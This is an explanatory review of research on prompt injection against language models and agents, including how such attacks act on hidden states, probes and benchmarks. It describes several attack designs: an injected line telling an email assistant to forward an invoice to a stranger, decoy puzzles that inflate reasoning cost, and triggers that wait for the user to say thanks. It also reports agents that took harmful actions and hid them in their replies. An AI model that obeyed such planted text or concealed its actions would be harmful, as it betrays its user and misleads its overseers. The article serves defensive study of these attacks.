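# How prompt injections affect a language model's internal processing, beyond what it outputs

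## What a prompt injection is and what can happen inside the model

A prompt injection is text that makes, or is meant to make, a language model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. The text can be in an email, a web page, a shared document or a code repository, and its writer needs no access to the model. In August, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, still put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications.

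Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, sort injections by how they reach the model. In a direct injection, the end user types the hostile text, perhaps to make a translation service do something other than translate. In an indirect injection, a third party plants it in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection and showed that it worked against systems including Bing Chat. An attacker can hide the text on a web page where human readers won't see it, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A jailbreak differs from an injection in that it targets the safety behaviour the model learned in training, and it often contradicts no earlier instruction.

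Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the latest message, which is from a supplier and gives a new delivery date, with an invoice attached. Near the bottom is an instruction for the assistant to forward the invoice to an address the user has never seen. Wallace and colleagues use a similar example, in which an email from "bob" contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the entire inbox.

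### One sequence, divided by tags

The model receives a conversation as one string, even though the screen shows separate turns. Software around the model joins the developer's system prompt, the user's request, the assistant's earlier output and the tool result (here, the supplier's email), then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls the result "one long token soup".

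The software inserts special markers, called role tags, around each segment of text to show whether it came from the system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its visible answer, or a tool. A user tag means roughly that a human is asking for something, and a tool tag means that the text is outside data. Attackers can't normally insert a real tag, because providers sanitise typed imitations, which may then reach the model as several ordinary tokens. But the supplier's email already sits between two real tool tags, and its author can write anything there.

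Text passes through the same layers of the model whatever its tags. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that these shared layers have no hard boundary to isolate instructions from data. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, made the same diagnosis at a security conference in June, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes current defences as attempts to lay the ideas of "instruction" and "data" over a technology that does not distinguish between them.

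That seems right as an account of the architecture, but it is a bit too strong for a trained model, since training does teach models to treat tagged segments differently. Training can't guarantee that they will, and experiments with role probes show that writing style can override a tag. Programmers do have a guarantee against SQL injection, an older attack in which user input runs as a database command. They can pass the command and the user's data separately, so that the data never runs. Wallace and colleagues take this as a model for solving prompt injection. The NCSC thinks the comparison is misleading and would rather treat the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something that holds real authority and that an outsider can trick into misusing it.

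### Whose instructions should count

If the architecture does not determine whose text has authority, training has to. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the instructions above it, as when a car-sales bot's customer asks for an answer in Spanish. If the instruction is misaligned, the model should ignore it and continue the task, refusing only when it cannot proceed. The email assistant should therefore write its summary and leave the invoice alone.

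The team trained the model to ignore misaligned instructions by giving the answer it would have given had it never seen them, a method they call context ignorance. To create examples of indirect injections, they trained a second model to plant confusing instructions in search results, then used the original answer as the target. They treated every instruction found while browsing or using tools as misaligned. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. The model also became more resistant to injections through tools that the training data had left out.

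This training targets the model's output, so two models that write the same clean summary would get the same score even if they computed it quite differently.

A later version of the rule, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of intended behaviour, gives quoted text and tool outputs "no authority by default" but lets a user delegate some. A user who asks a coding agent to build a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file, so a flat ban on instructions in tool results would make the agent worse at its job. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the chain of command was "fundamentally unchanged" and that the list of risks now included third-party manipulation.

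OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a newer training method that uses reinforcement learning on deliberately simple conflicts, so that a short script can check the answer. For example, a privileged message allows only "Yes" or "No", while a less privileged one calls for a different answer. The evaluations again scored what the model wrote. Training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.76 to 0.91 on conflicts between developer and user drawn from TensorTrust, an online game of attack and defence. The model also resisted more injections in tool outputs.

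### Presence, recognition, influence and compliance

Four things can be true of the supplier's email, and everyday talk of an attack "working" or "failing" runs them together.

*Presence* means the input contains the injected instruction. The model is exposed to it as soon as the tool result arrives, whatever the model does next. *Recognition* means the model internally represents the instruction as suspicious, fake or an attack, though it may never mention this in its output. *Influence* means the instruction changes the computation that forms the response or the next action. *Compliance* means the model visibly follows the instruction, in this case by sending the invoice to the stranger.

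| Case | Presence | Recognition | Influence | Compliance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised and ignored | yes | yes | no | no | An ordinary summary; the invoice stays put |
| Recognised and obeyed | yes | yes | yes | yes | The stranger gets the invoice |
| Obeyed without recognition | yes | no | yes | yes | The stranger gets the invoice |
| Ignored, but the summary changes | yes | either | yes | no | The invoice stays put; the summary omits the delivery date |

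A user can't tell an assistant that recognised the attack and obeyed it from one that never noticed it, but the two need different fixes. A model that misses the attack needs to get better at spotting it, while a model that spots it and obeys anyway has a fault somewhere between what it represents and what it does. There is evidence for something close to this second failure. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, covering 634 turns in which an injection was present and an internal detector had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took a non-defensive action. "Non-defensive" is a looser standard than full compliance, so the figure is not a rate of obedience.

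Influence is the hardest of the four to establish. The natural test is to compare the model's summaries of the same email with and without the injected line, running each version several times because outputs vary by chance. A difference shows influence, but finding none does not rule it out, since the line may have altered the computation in a way that did not show in those summaries.

An injection can also influence a response without harming it. In one example from the *Model Spec*, a user pastes in an article with a postscript about forwarding emails that contain "SSN", the abbreviation for a US social security number. In the approved response, the model drafts the text the user wanted and then asks whether the postscript was intentional. The injected line plainly changed that response for the better, yet under context ignorance the ideal answer would show no trace of it. So even the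 rules differ on whether a good response should mention an injection.

### Hidden states, attention and the reading pass

We can check whether an injection is present by reading the input, and whether the model complied by reading the output. To find out whether the model recognized the injection or was influenced by it, we have to examine the numbers the model computes in between.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state or activation. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. The token "forward" in the injected line might enter a layer as (0.2, 1.0, −0.5). The layer computes an update, perhaps (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), and adds it, so the next layer receives (0.5, 0.8, −0.4). The running vector that each layer receives and updates is called the residual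 stream. Because layers add to it, information added early can remain through the last layer unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between tokens. In these models, each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives a token a weighted mixture of information from itself and the tokens before it, with weights that sum to 1. Just before the summary begins, one head might put 0.6 of its weight on the user's request, 0.3 on the supplier's news and 0.1 on the injected line. If the injection succeeds, the injected line's weight might rise to 0.5. Because a token receives no information from later tokens, the injected line can't alter the hidden states of the user's request, which came earlier, but it can alter those of any later token, including all of the answer.

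The model computes all the input's hidden states in the reading pass, also called prefill, before it produces its first output token. A 400-token input to a 32-layer model produces 12,800 hidden states. An injected line of 15 tokens accounts for 480 of them directly, and later tokens may also carry its effects. An ordinary model doesn't skip a segment because the tag marks it as untrusted, so when it ignores an instruction, it has already processed the text. Internal detectors are attractive partly because this processing happens before any output. As Gupta and Tembey note, a score available before generation could block the prompt before the assistant calls any tool.

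### Probes, steering and AUROC

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether a property can be read from them. They collect hidden states from many emails, label each by whether the email contained an injection, and fit one weight per entry plus a constant. Suppose the fitted weights are (1, 2, −1) and the constant is −1. For the hidden state above, the sum is 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.5, which the logistic formula converts to a 0.82 probability that the email contained an injection. For a token from a harmless email with hidden state (0.4, 0.1, 0.3), the sum is −0.7 and the probability is 0.33.

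If a probe does well on emails it was not fitted to, this shows only that the hidden states carry information that separates the two groups. The model may not use that information. A probe could probably also tell whether the supplier used British or American spelling, even if the summary would be the same either way. The probe may also have learned the wrong property. If the injected emails in the collection were longer than the clean ones, a probe that detects length would appear to detect attacks. Gupta and Tembey cite a case in which length, position or surface appearance could account for a detector's headline score.

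To find out whether the model uses a direction in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states. Steering does this by adding or subtracting a vector. For example, subtracting half of the probe's weights, (0.5, 1.0, −0.5), from (0.5, 0.8, −0.4) gives (0.0, −0.2, 0.1), and the probe's estimate drops from 0.82 to 0.18. The drop follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show that the model uses the direction. To test that, researchers let the model continue from the altered state and check whether it still sends the invoice. If it doesn't, and subtracting a random vector of the same size has no such effect, the direction probably plays some part in the behaviour. The random comparison is needed because a large enough change in any direction can break the model.

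AUROC, the usual score for detectors, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three injected emails score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the injected email scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC does not determine which score should trigger an alarm, and that choice matters a lot when attacks are rare. If one email in ten thousand contains an injection, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean emails raises about a hundred false alarms for each real attack.

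An AUROC also depends on which cases count as positive. If every email with an injected line counts, the score measures how well the detector picks up the presence of an injection. The same detector may score much higher or lower if only the emails that got the invoice forwarded count. For this reason, Gupta and Tembey report successful and unsuccessful attacks separately.

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests, and developers judge the training by the model's outputs. An assistant that declines to forward the invoice passes, even if the injected line changed its summary.

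## Tests that look only at the output

Most of what researchers know about prompt injection comes from running a model and looking at what it wrote or did. These tests are inexpensive to run and work on models whose weights aren't public. They also show whether the stranger got the invoice, which is what a user cares about most. They measure compliance well but reveal much less about influence and recognition.

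### The witness test

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, wanted to know how differently a model treats instructions and data when there is no attacker and nobody asks for anything harmful. They took an ordinary task, added a small unrelated instruction, and ran the model twice with the extra instruction in a different place each time. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a dull product launch, and the extra instruction is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." The answer is "murder", a word that hardly belongs in a verdict on a product launch. If it appears, the model almost certainly answered the question. The team calls such a word a witness. (They call the extra instruction a "probe", but it has nothing to do with linear probes.)

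In one run, the crow question is in the instruction part of the input, and the model should answer it. In the other, it is in the data part beside the sentence about the launch, and the model should treat it as more text to classify.

The paper starts from an ideal score. Let s be the task, d the data, x the extra instruction, and g(s, d) the probability distribution over the model's possible answers. The score is then the average, over many cases, of

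D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. A model that simply joined the two parts into one string would give the same distribution both times and score 0. Nobody can compute this for a real model, because the set of possible answers is far too large, so the team counts witness words instead. Let A be the number of cases in which the witness appears when the extra instruction is in the instruction part. Let B be the number of those same cases in which it also appears when the extra instruction is in the data part. Then, for n cases,

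separation score = (A − B) ÷ A

utility score = A ÷ n

Here are ten invented cases:

| Extra instruction in the instruction part | Extra instruction in the data part | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| witness appears | no witness | 5 |
| witness appears | witness appears | 3 |
| no witness | no witness | 1 |
| no witness | witness appears | 1 |

A is 8 and B is 3, so the separation score is 5/8, or 62.5%, and the utility score is 80%. The separation score leaves out the last two rows, which makes sense because if a model can't name a group of crows when it should, its failure to name one when it shouldn't isn't useful evidence. But a high score can then rest on a small share of the cases. With its best prompt, the small model Gemma-2B had a separation score of 92.4% and a utility score of 15.3%, so its separation score came from about 1,400 of the 9,160 cases in the dataset.

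The team built those cases from 300 subtasks, which GPT-4 generated from 30 handwritten tasks, and 100 handwritten pairs of an extra instruction and its witness. They tested nine models, all now old, using the system prompt as the instruction part and the user's message as the data part. Separation scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once and leave the second undone, which would mean that some of the apparent separation was a lack of ability.

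The setup was also a bit unfair, since models are trained to follow instructions in user messages. So the team tried telling each model which block to obey and which to treat as data. This raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though it still answered a question it had been told to ignore in roughly 400 cases. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it was used to help write the dataset. Phi-3-mini reached only 30.8%. Fine-tuning raised the average score for the seven open-weight models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

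### Rotating the data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, changed the architecture. In an ordinary model, a token's embedding, the vector it has before the first layer, is the same wherever the token occurs. The word "forward" has the same embedding in the user's request and in the supplier's email, so the model has to use context to distinguish the instruction from the data. *ASIDE* rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that the embedding itself marks the token as data.

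The method splits the entries of the embedding vector into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). An embedding of (0.2, 1.0, −0.5, 0.3) becomes (−1.0, 0.2, −0.3, −0.5), which has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it. The rotation adds no trainable parameters. The software around the model chooses which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so an email's tokens are rotated whatever markers an attacker imitates in it.

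The team applied ASIDE to six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they gave the same training to models with normal embeddings, along with special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. ASIDE had the higher separation score on all six models, with gains ranging from 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B (68.7% to 81.0%) to 44.1 points on Mistral 7B.

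Mistral's gain is somewhat suspect because its utility score on the same dataset fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the fall to a brittle measure, and a separate test of answer quality showed no loss. Qwen3 8B's result is clearer, since its separation score rose from 45.3% to 71.4% and its utility also rose. ASIDE also helped against actual injections, lowering the average success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other text.

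The researchers then examined the models' internal processing, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using examples in which the data often looked like an instruction. With normal embeddings, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With ASIDE, they were 100% accurate on the embeddings themselves, which is unsurprising because ASIDE rotates the data tokens' embeddings. The more informative result is that ASIDE kept the highest accuracy in later layers. A rival method, which adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them, also began at 100% but fell to about the normal model's level.

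The team also fitted a direction in the hidden states that separates text containing an instruction from text without one. When they put an extra instruction in the data part, 39% of its tokens fell on the "instruction" side of that direction in the normal model, compared with 15% in the ASIDE model. Witness words can't measure this. The result is still a correlation, so on 1,000 cases the researchers also gave the extra instruction its unrotated embeddings and left the rest of the input unchanged. The ASIDE model then followed the instruction almost twice as often, so the rotation itself provides some of the protection.

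ASIDE needs someone to decide in advance which text is data, and the team tested it only on single exchanges. Deciding in advance suits an email assistant, but it is less suited to a coding agent that should follow a project's README file, because the same file can contain both instructions the agent should follow and text that should have no authority.

The separation score doesn't compare the model's answer with the one it would have given to clean input, because both runs contain the extra instruction. Neither paper closes this gap. If the crow question caused a model to call the sentence "neutral" instead of "negative", and the word "murder" never appeared, the case would count as good separation. In the examples that Zverev and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 does answer "neutral" where most of the other models answer "negative", but the examples don't show whether the crow question caused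 the difference.

### AgentDojo and the spoiled task

A clean run is more practical for an agent that can send emails and move money, because ordinary code can check whether the agent did its job. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the *AgentDojo* benchmark around this idea. It puts an agent in one of four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency or a bank. A user gives the agent a task, and the material it will read while working contains an attacker's instruction. The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairings.

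After each run, the code inspects the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account to see what changed. The team avoided using another language model as the judge, since an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairings in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
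- Attack success rate is the share of pairings in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An email assistant can ignore the injected line and still fail the user's task by omitting the delivery date. If the injected line caused the omission, it affected the assistant even though the assistant didn't follow it.

Published averages only hint that failed attacks also make a model worse at the user's task. GPT-4o solved 69.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.1% under attack, and it carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of pairings of a task with an attack, so successful attacks could account for its whole drop. Claude 3 Opus fell by about 14 points, from 66.6% to 52.5%, although attacks succeeded in only 11.3% of pairings. Even if every successful attack ruined a task the model would otherwise have solved, failed attacks would still account for about three points of the drop. But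 each solve rate has a margin of error of nearly four points, so those three points could be noise. Settling the question would take repeated runs of each task, with and without the injection.

AgentDojo sometimes reports the share of pairings in which the agent did not solve the user's task, which it calls the "untargeted attack success rate". The name can mislead, because the rate includes failures that the attack did not cause. GPT-4o's rate was 32.8% under a weak attack that only added a "TODO" line, but it failed 31% of tasks with no attack at all.

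The ordinary attack success rate can miss injections that affected the model. Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in just under 1% of pairings, but it also solved only a quarter of the users' tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked on them. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, AgentDojo therefore also checks whether an agent can do the injected task when a user asks for it directly. Scoring is also all or nothing. The goal of one injection was to make a travel agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Its success rate against GPT-4o was 0%, although the model often did one of the two.

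The benchmark's usefulness now extends beyond outputs, since researchers have trained hidden-state probes on AgentDojo runs.

### Attack success rates in late 2026

A fixed list of attacks becomes a weaker test as developers train models against it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that recruited people to keep inventing new attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI laboratories and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

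The attackers had one advantage, since they could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as estimates of how often attacks happen in the real world.

In another respect, the rates understate how often agents complied. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. If the agent marked an urgent email as read and then mentioned it, the attack didn't count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its headline rate.

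Rates per attempt also don't show how the successes were spread across scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but attackers beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The attacks that beat it were unusually strong. When the team replayed 44 of them on the other models, they worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

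Laboratories publish their own figures in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covered an update to OpenAI's card for the GPT-5.6 models. The direct attacks in that update came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models.

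| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition | 8.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, added safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
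| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct attacks | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |

The models in this table can't be fairly ranked against each other because the attacks, the settings and the number of tries all differ. Comparing results within a single model is more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 75 times as likely to follow an instruction in tool output or other outside material as one from a user trying to override its orders. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in one environment, but in another, a persistent attacker succeeded more than half the time.

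If every attempt on the graphical interface had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would bring the breach rate to 86%. The actual rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Some scenarios are probably breached within a few attempts while others withstand almost all of them, so an average rate doesn't describe either group very well.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, although it performed about as well as the company's other recent models against attacks on agents in general.

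### What a missing witness leaves open

Suppose a model reads the sentence about the product launch, with the crow question in the data part, and replies only that the sentiment is negative. A test of the output would give the model the same score whether it treated the question as text to classify throughout or represented the question as an instruction at some middle layer and then overrode it. The score would also be the same if the model were to act on the injected text later. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an injection could tell an agent to "wait" until the user gives it a task that requires the right tools.

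Suppose one model never treats data as instructions, while another treats the injected text as an instruction but narrowly overrides it. Both could pass a test that looks only at the output, but they would probably not be equally safe. An attacker gains little by rewording the text against the first model, but slightly different wording might be enough to make the second comply.

Comparing outputs from repeated runs with and without the injected text could show that the injection influenced the model, even if the witness (the text expected in the output if the model follows the injection) never appeared. But this comparison could not distinguish a model that never represented the instruction internally from one that did and then completely suppressed its effect on the output.

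The competition raises the opposite worry, because an agent that has already followed an injected instruction can still write a reply that shows no sign of it. Checking the agent's tool calls catches many of these cases. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether probes on internal activations could detect concealed attacks that someone reading only the reply would miss. An injected instruction may also have no effect until a particular task comes up, and a longer test would expose it only if the test included that task.

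## Injected text that adds reasoning or waits for a trigger

An attacker can design an injection to pass the usual output tests. One design makes the model do extra work in its private reasoning but leaves the final answer largely unchanged. Another has no visible effect until a turn or more after the model reads it, when the user says or does a particular thing.

### Extra reasoning behind an ordinary answer

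A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Users rarely see these reasoning tokens in full, but the tokens cost money. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed in *OverThink* that injected text can multiply the number of reasoning tokens. They planted a long, harmless puzzle, which they call a decoy, in material that a model would retrieve to answer a question. They wanted the model to solve the puzzle, which would increase the cost, and still answer the question correctly.

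The amount of reasoning a puzzle triggers depends more on its structure than on how hard it is for people. Three older models used an average of about 21,000 reasoning tokens on Sudoku, but about 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a task with many small, easily checked steps keeps a model checking its work and backtracking. They chose Markov decision process problems, which involve calculating the long-run reward of moving between states. They then had a language model generate variants and kept those that triggered the most reasoning.

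Simply telling the models to solve the puzzle privately tended to fail. They needed a reason to solve it, so the injected text made a trivial detail of the answer, such as one extra word, depend on the result. A model that follows this instruction does so almost entirely in reasoning that the user never sees.

The main experiment put the same general-purpose decoy in front of nine models. The questions came from FreshQA (facts, with retrieved web pages to help), SQuAD (questions about a short passage) and MuSR (stories that take several steps of reasoning). These are some of the results:

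| Model | Questions | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, decoy | Increase | Accuracy, clean to decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% to 95% |
| o1 | SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100% to 100% |
| GPT-5 | FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 6× | 84% to 80% |
| GPT-5 | SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 20× | 100% to 99% |
| GPT-5 | MuSR murder mysteries | 1,030 | 5,770 | 6× | 80% to 74% |
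| Claude 3.7 | FreshQA | 340 | 1,710 | 5× | 78% to 83% |
| Claude 3.7 | MuSR murder mysteries | 670 | 1,810 | 3× | 80% to 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MuSR murder mysteries | 380 | 710 | 2× | 58% to 52% |

The 46-fold increase is so large mostly because the original questions were easy. The decoy added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on every kind of question, although o1 used anywhere from 160 to 1,300 without it. The decoy seems to add a roughly fixed amount of reasoning for a given model, so the number of added tokens is a better measure of its effect than the ratio.

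Accuracy barely changed for most models on FreshQA and SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, it fell in eight of the nine models, with an average drop of five to six points across all nine. Each mystery probably counts for two points, so one model's drop could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for drops in eight of nine. The claim that the answer stays the same is therefore slightly overstated when the real question is hard.

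Kumar and colleagues also tailored decoy puzzles to each page, so that the puzzles seemed relevant to the topic. The strongest of these made GPT-5 use about 15,500 reasoning tokens on FreshQA, nearly 28 times as many as without the injection. Accuracy stayed at 86%, but the score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100% to 90%, so some answers contained traces of the puzzle.

### What the reasoning traces show

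The paper includes reasoning traces for three wordings of the attack on the same murder mystery. In one, the model called the calculation inappropriate and decided the case on the story's evidence alone. In another, it set out to do the calculation, found it too long and assumed a result. With the wording that worked best, the model called the prompt "strange", but did the calculation and followed the instruction about the extra word. The model named the same suspect in all three traces.

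The answers alone would therefore not distinguish a model that rejected the decoy from one that solved it. In the third trace, the model also found the prompt strange but did not resist it, although finding a prompt strange is weaker than identifying an attack. Three printed examples can't show how often this happens, and because the model writes the traces, they may leave out part of the computation behind the answer.

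### Newer models and coding agents

A 2026 revision of the paper added newer models. Under attack, OpenAI's o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 used 3,610, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 used 1,710 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. These figures, which match the FreshQA results, fit that conclusion, but on SQuAD GPT-5 used fewer tokens under attack than o3-mini (2,940 against 4,900). The totals also include reasoning the models would have done without the attack, so the Fable 5 figure alone doesn't show how many tokens the decoy added.

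The team also hid decoys in the files that coding agents read. Decoys in skill files, which hold reusable instructions for a type of task, had the largest effect. They raised the number of reasoning tokens from 722 to 9,175 for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, from 186 to 795 for Codex with GPT-5.4, and from 225 to 622 for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Every agent still passed all the unit tests for the software it was writing.

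Codex's reasoning grew by about 600 tokens, but its ordinary output grew by about 7,300. Agents sometimes wrote additional scripts to solve the puzzle, so a monitor that counted only reasoning tokens would have missed most of the extra work.

### Token counts and delay as signs of influence

Token counts are an easy way to compare runs with and without the suspect text. The totals should include any tokens the agent uses for tool calls and files.

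The main difficulty is that token use varies widely between runs of the same problem. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems. The highest token count for a problem was typically about twice the lowest, and some runs differed by a factor of 30. A 46-fold increase would probably show up within a few runs, but it would take many runs to detect Claude Code's 1.1-fold increase when the decoy was in a code file.

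An increase in reasoning also doesn't prove that the model followed an instruction. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that lengthens reasoning by planting contradictions in retrieved documents. Kumar and colleagues got increases of 1.5 to 2.7 times from pictures of apples, cats and other everyday things, largely by adding irrelevant detail. A fair comparison therefore needs a third condition, in which the model reads harmless text of similar length and difficulty.

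Delay is the only one of these signs that many users can observe. At 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed made up for this example, 7,000 extra tokens would add more than two minutes. Delay is a poorer measure than the token count because it also depends on server load. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that input could already slow down older systems, but that variable reasoning length gives attackers a far wider range to work with. Attackers don't need a retrieved page, since *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports prompts typed directly to the model that draw 6.5 to 7 times as much reasoning as ordinary questions.

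The decoy still raised o1's reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940 when the model was set to low effort. Kumar and colleagues also tried three guardrail products, and none flagged any of the attacks, presumably because a maths exercise doesn't look harmful.

Measurements inside the model can give earlier warning of some kinds of wasted reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tracked how each new token divides its attention between the prompt and the text the model has generated so far. When reasoning ran out of control, attention departed from its normal pattern before the model began to repeat itself. Pushing attention back towards the normal pattern reduced the rate of endless loops by 9.8 percentage points on average across five models. Tracking attention this way might not catch a decoy, though, because a model working steadily through a planted puzzle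 isn't stuck in a loop.

### An instruction that waits

The supplier's email could instead tell the assistant to forward the invoice to the stranger once the user says thank you. The assistant summarises the email correctly, then forwards the invoice when the user thanks it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of conditional injection an explosive prompt.

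The study used 896 matched pairs of attacks in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Both attacks in a pair had the same goal, document and tools, but one gave a plain order and the other made the order conditional on a trigger. In the first of each run's two turns, the agent did a harmless task that involved reading the document. In the second, the user sent the trigger message. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the harmful tool call and the call ran, so that money moved or an email went out in the simulation.

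Across seven models, the conditional version succeeded 16.5% of the time on average and the plain version 2.4%.

| Model | Plain order | Conditional, first turn | Conditional, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
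| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The plain order also had two turns, and all of its successes came in the first, so the conditional version didn't succeed more often just because it had a second chance. The small Llama model is a partial exception to the delayed pattern, since it often carried out the "delayed" order immediately.

Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of capable, well-aligned models in particular. Grok-4.20 fits that account, but the Qwen models don't, because they resisted both versions almost completely and often flagged the text as phishing. None of the seven models was among the strongest available when the team tested them in August 2026.

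The attacks' success rate depended heavily on the trigger. Grok-4.20 carried out 59.6% of the attacks that waited for a closing remark such as "thanks" or "bye", against 19.3% of those that waited for a cue built on an action verb. The team says it chose closing remarks because users pay little attention at that point, which explains why an attacker would use them but not why the model obeys. Perhaps a closing remark leaves the model with no other task to compete with the planted instruction.

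The team also tried nine production agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. For most of them, the team put the attack in a repository's README file and counted it as successful if planted data reached an endpoint the team controlled. The conditional version succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the agent, and the plain version in at most 3%. With 30 trials per agent, the margins of error are wide, and the true rate for Codex, measured at 43%, could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Several of the agents ran on small, inexpensive models. The gap between the two versions is too large to be chance, but the team tested only one kind of plain attack, and a better-written one might narrow the gap.

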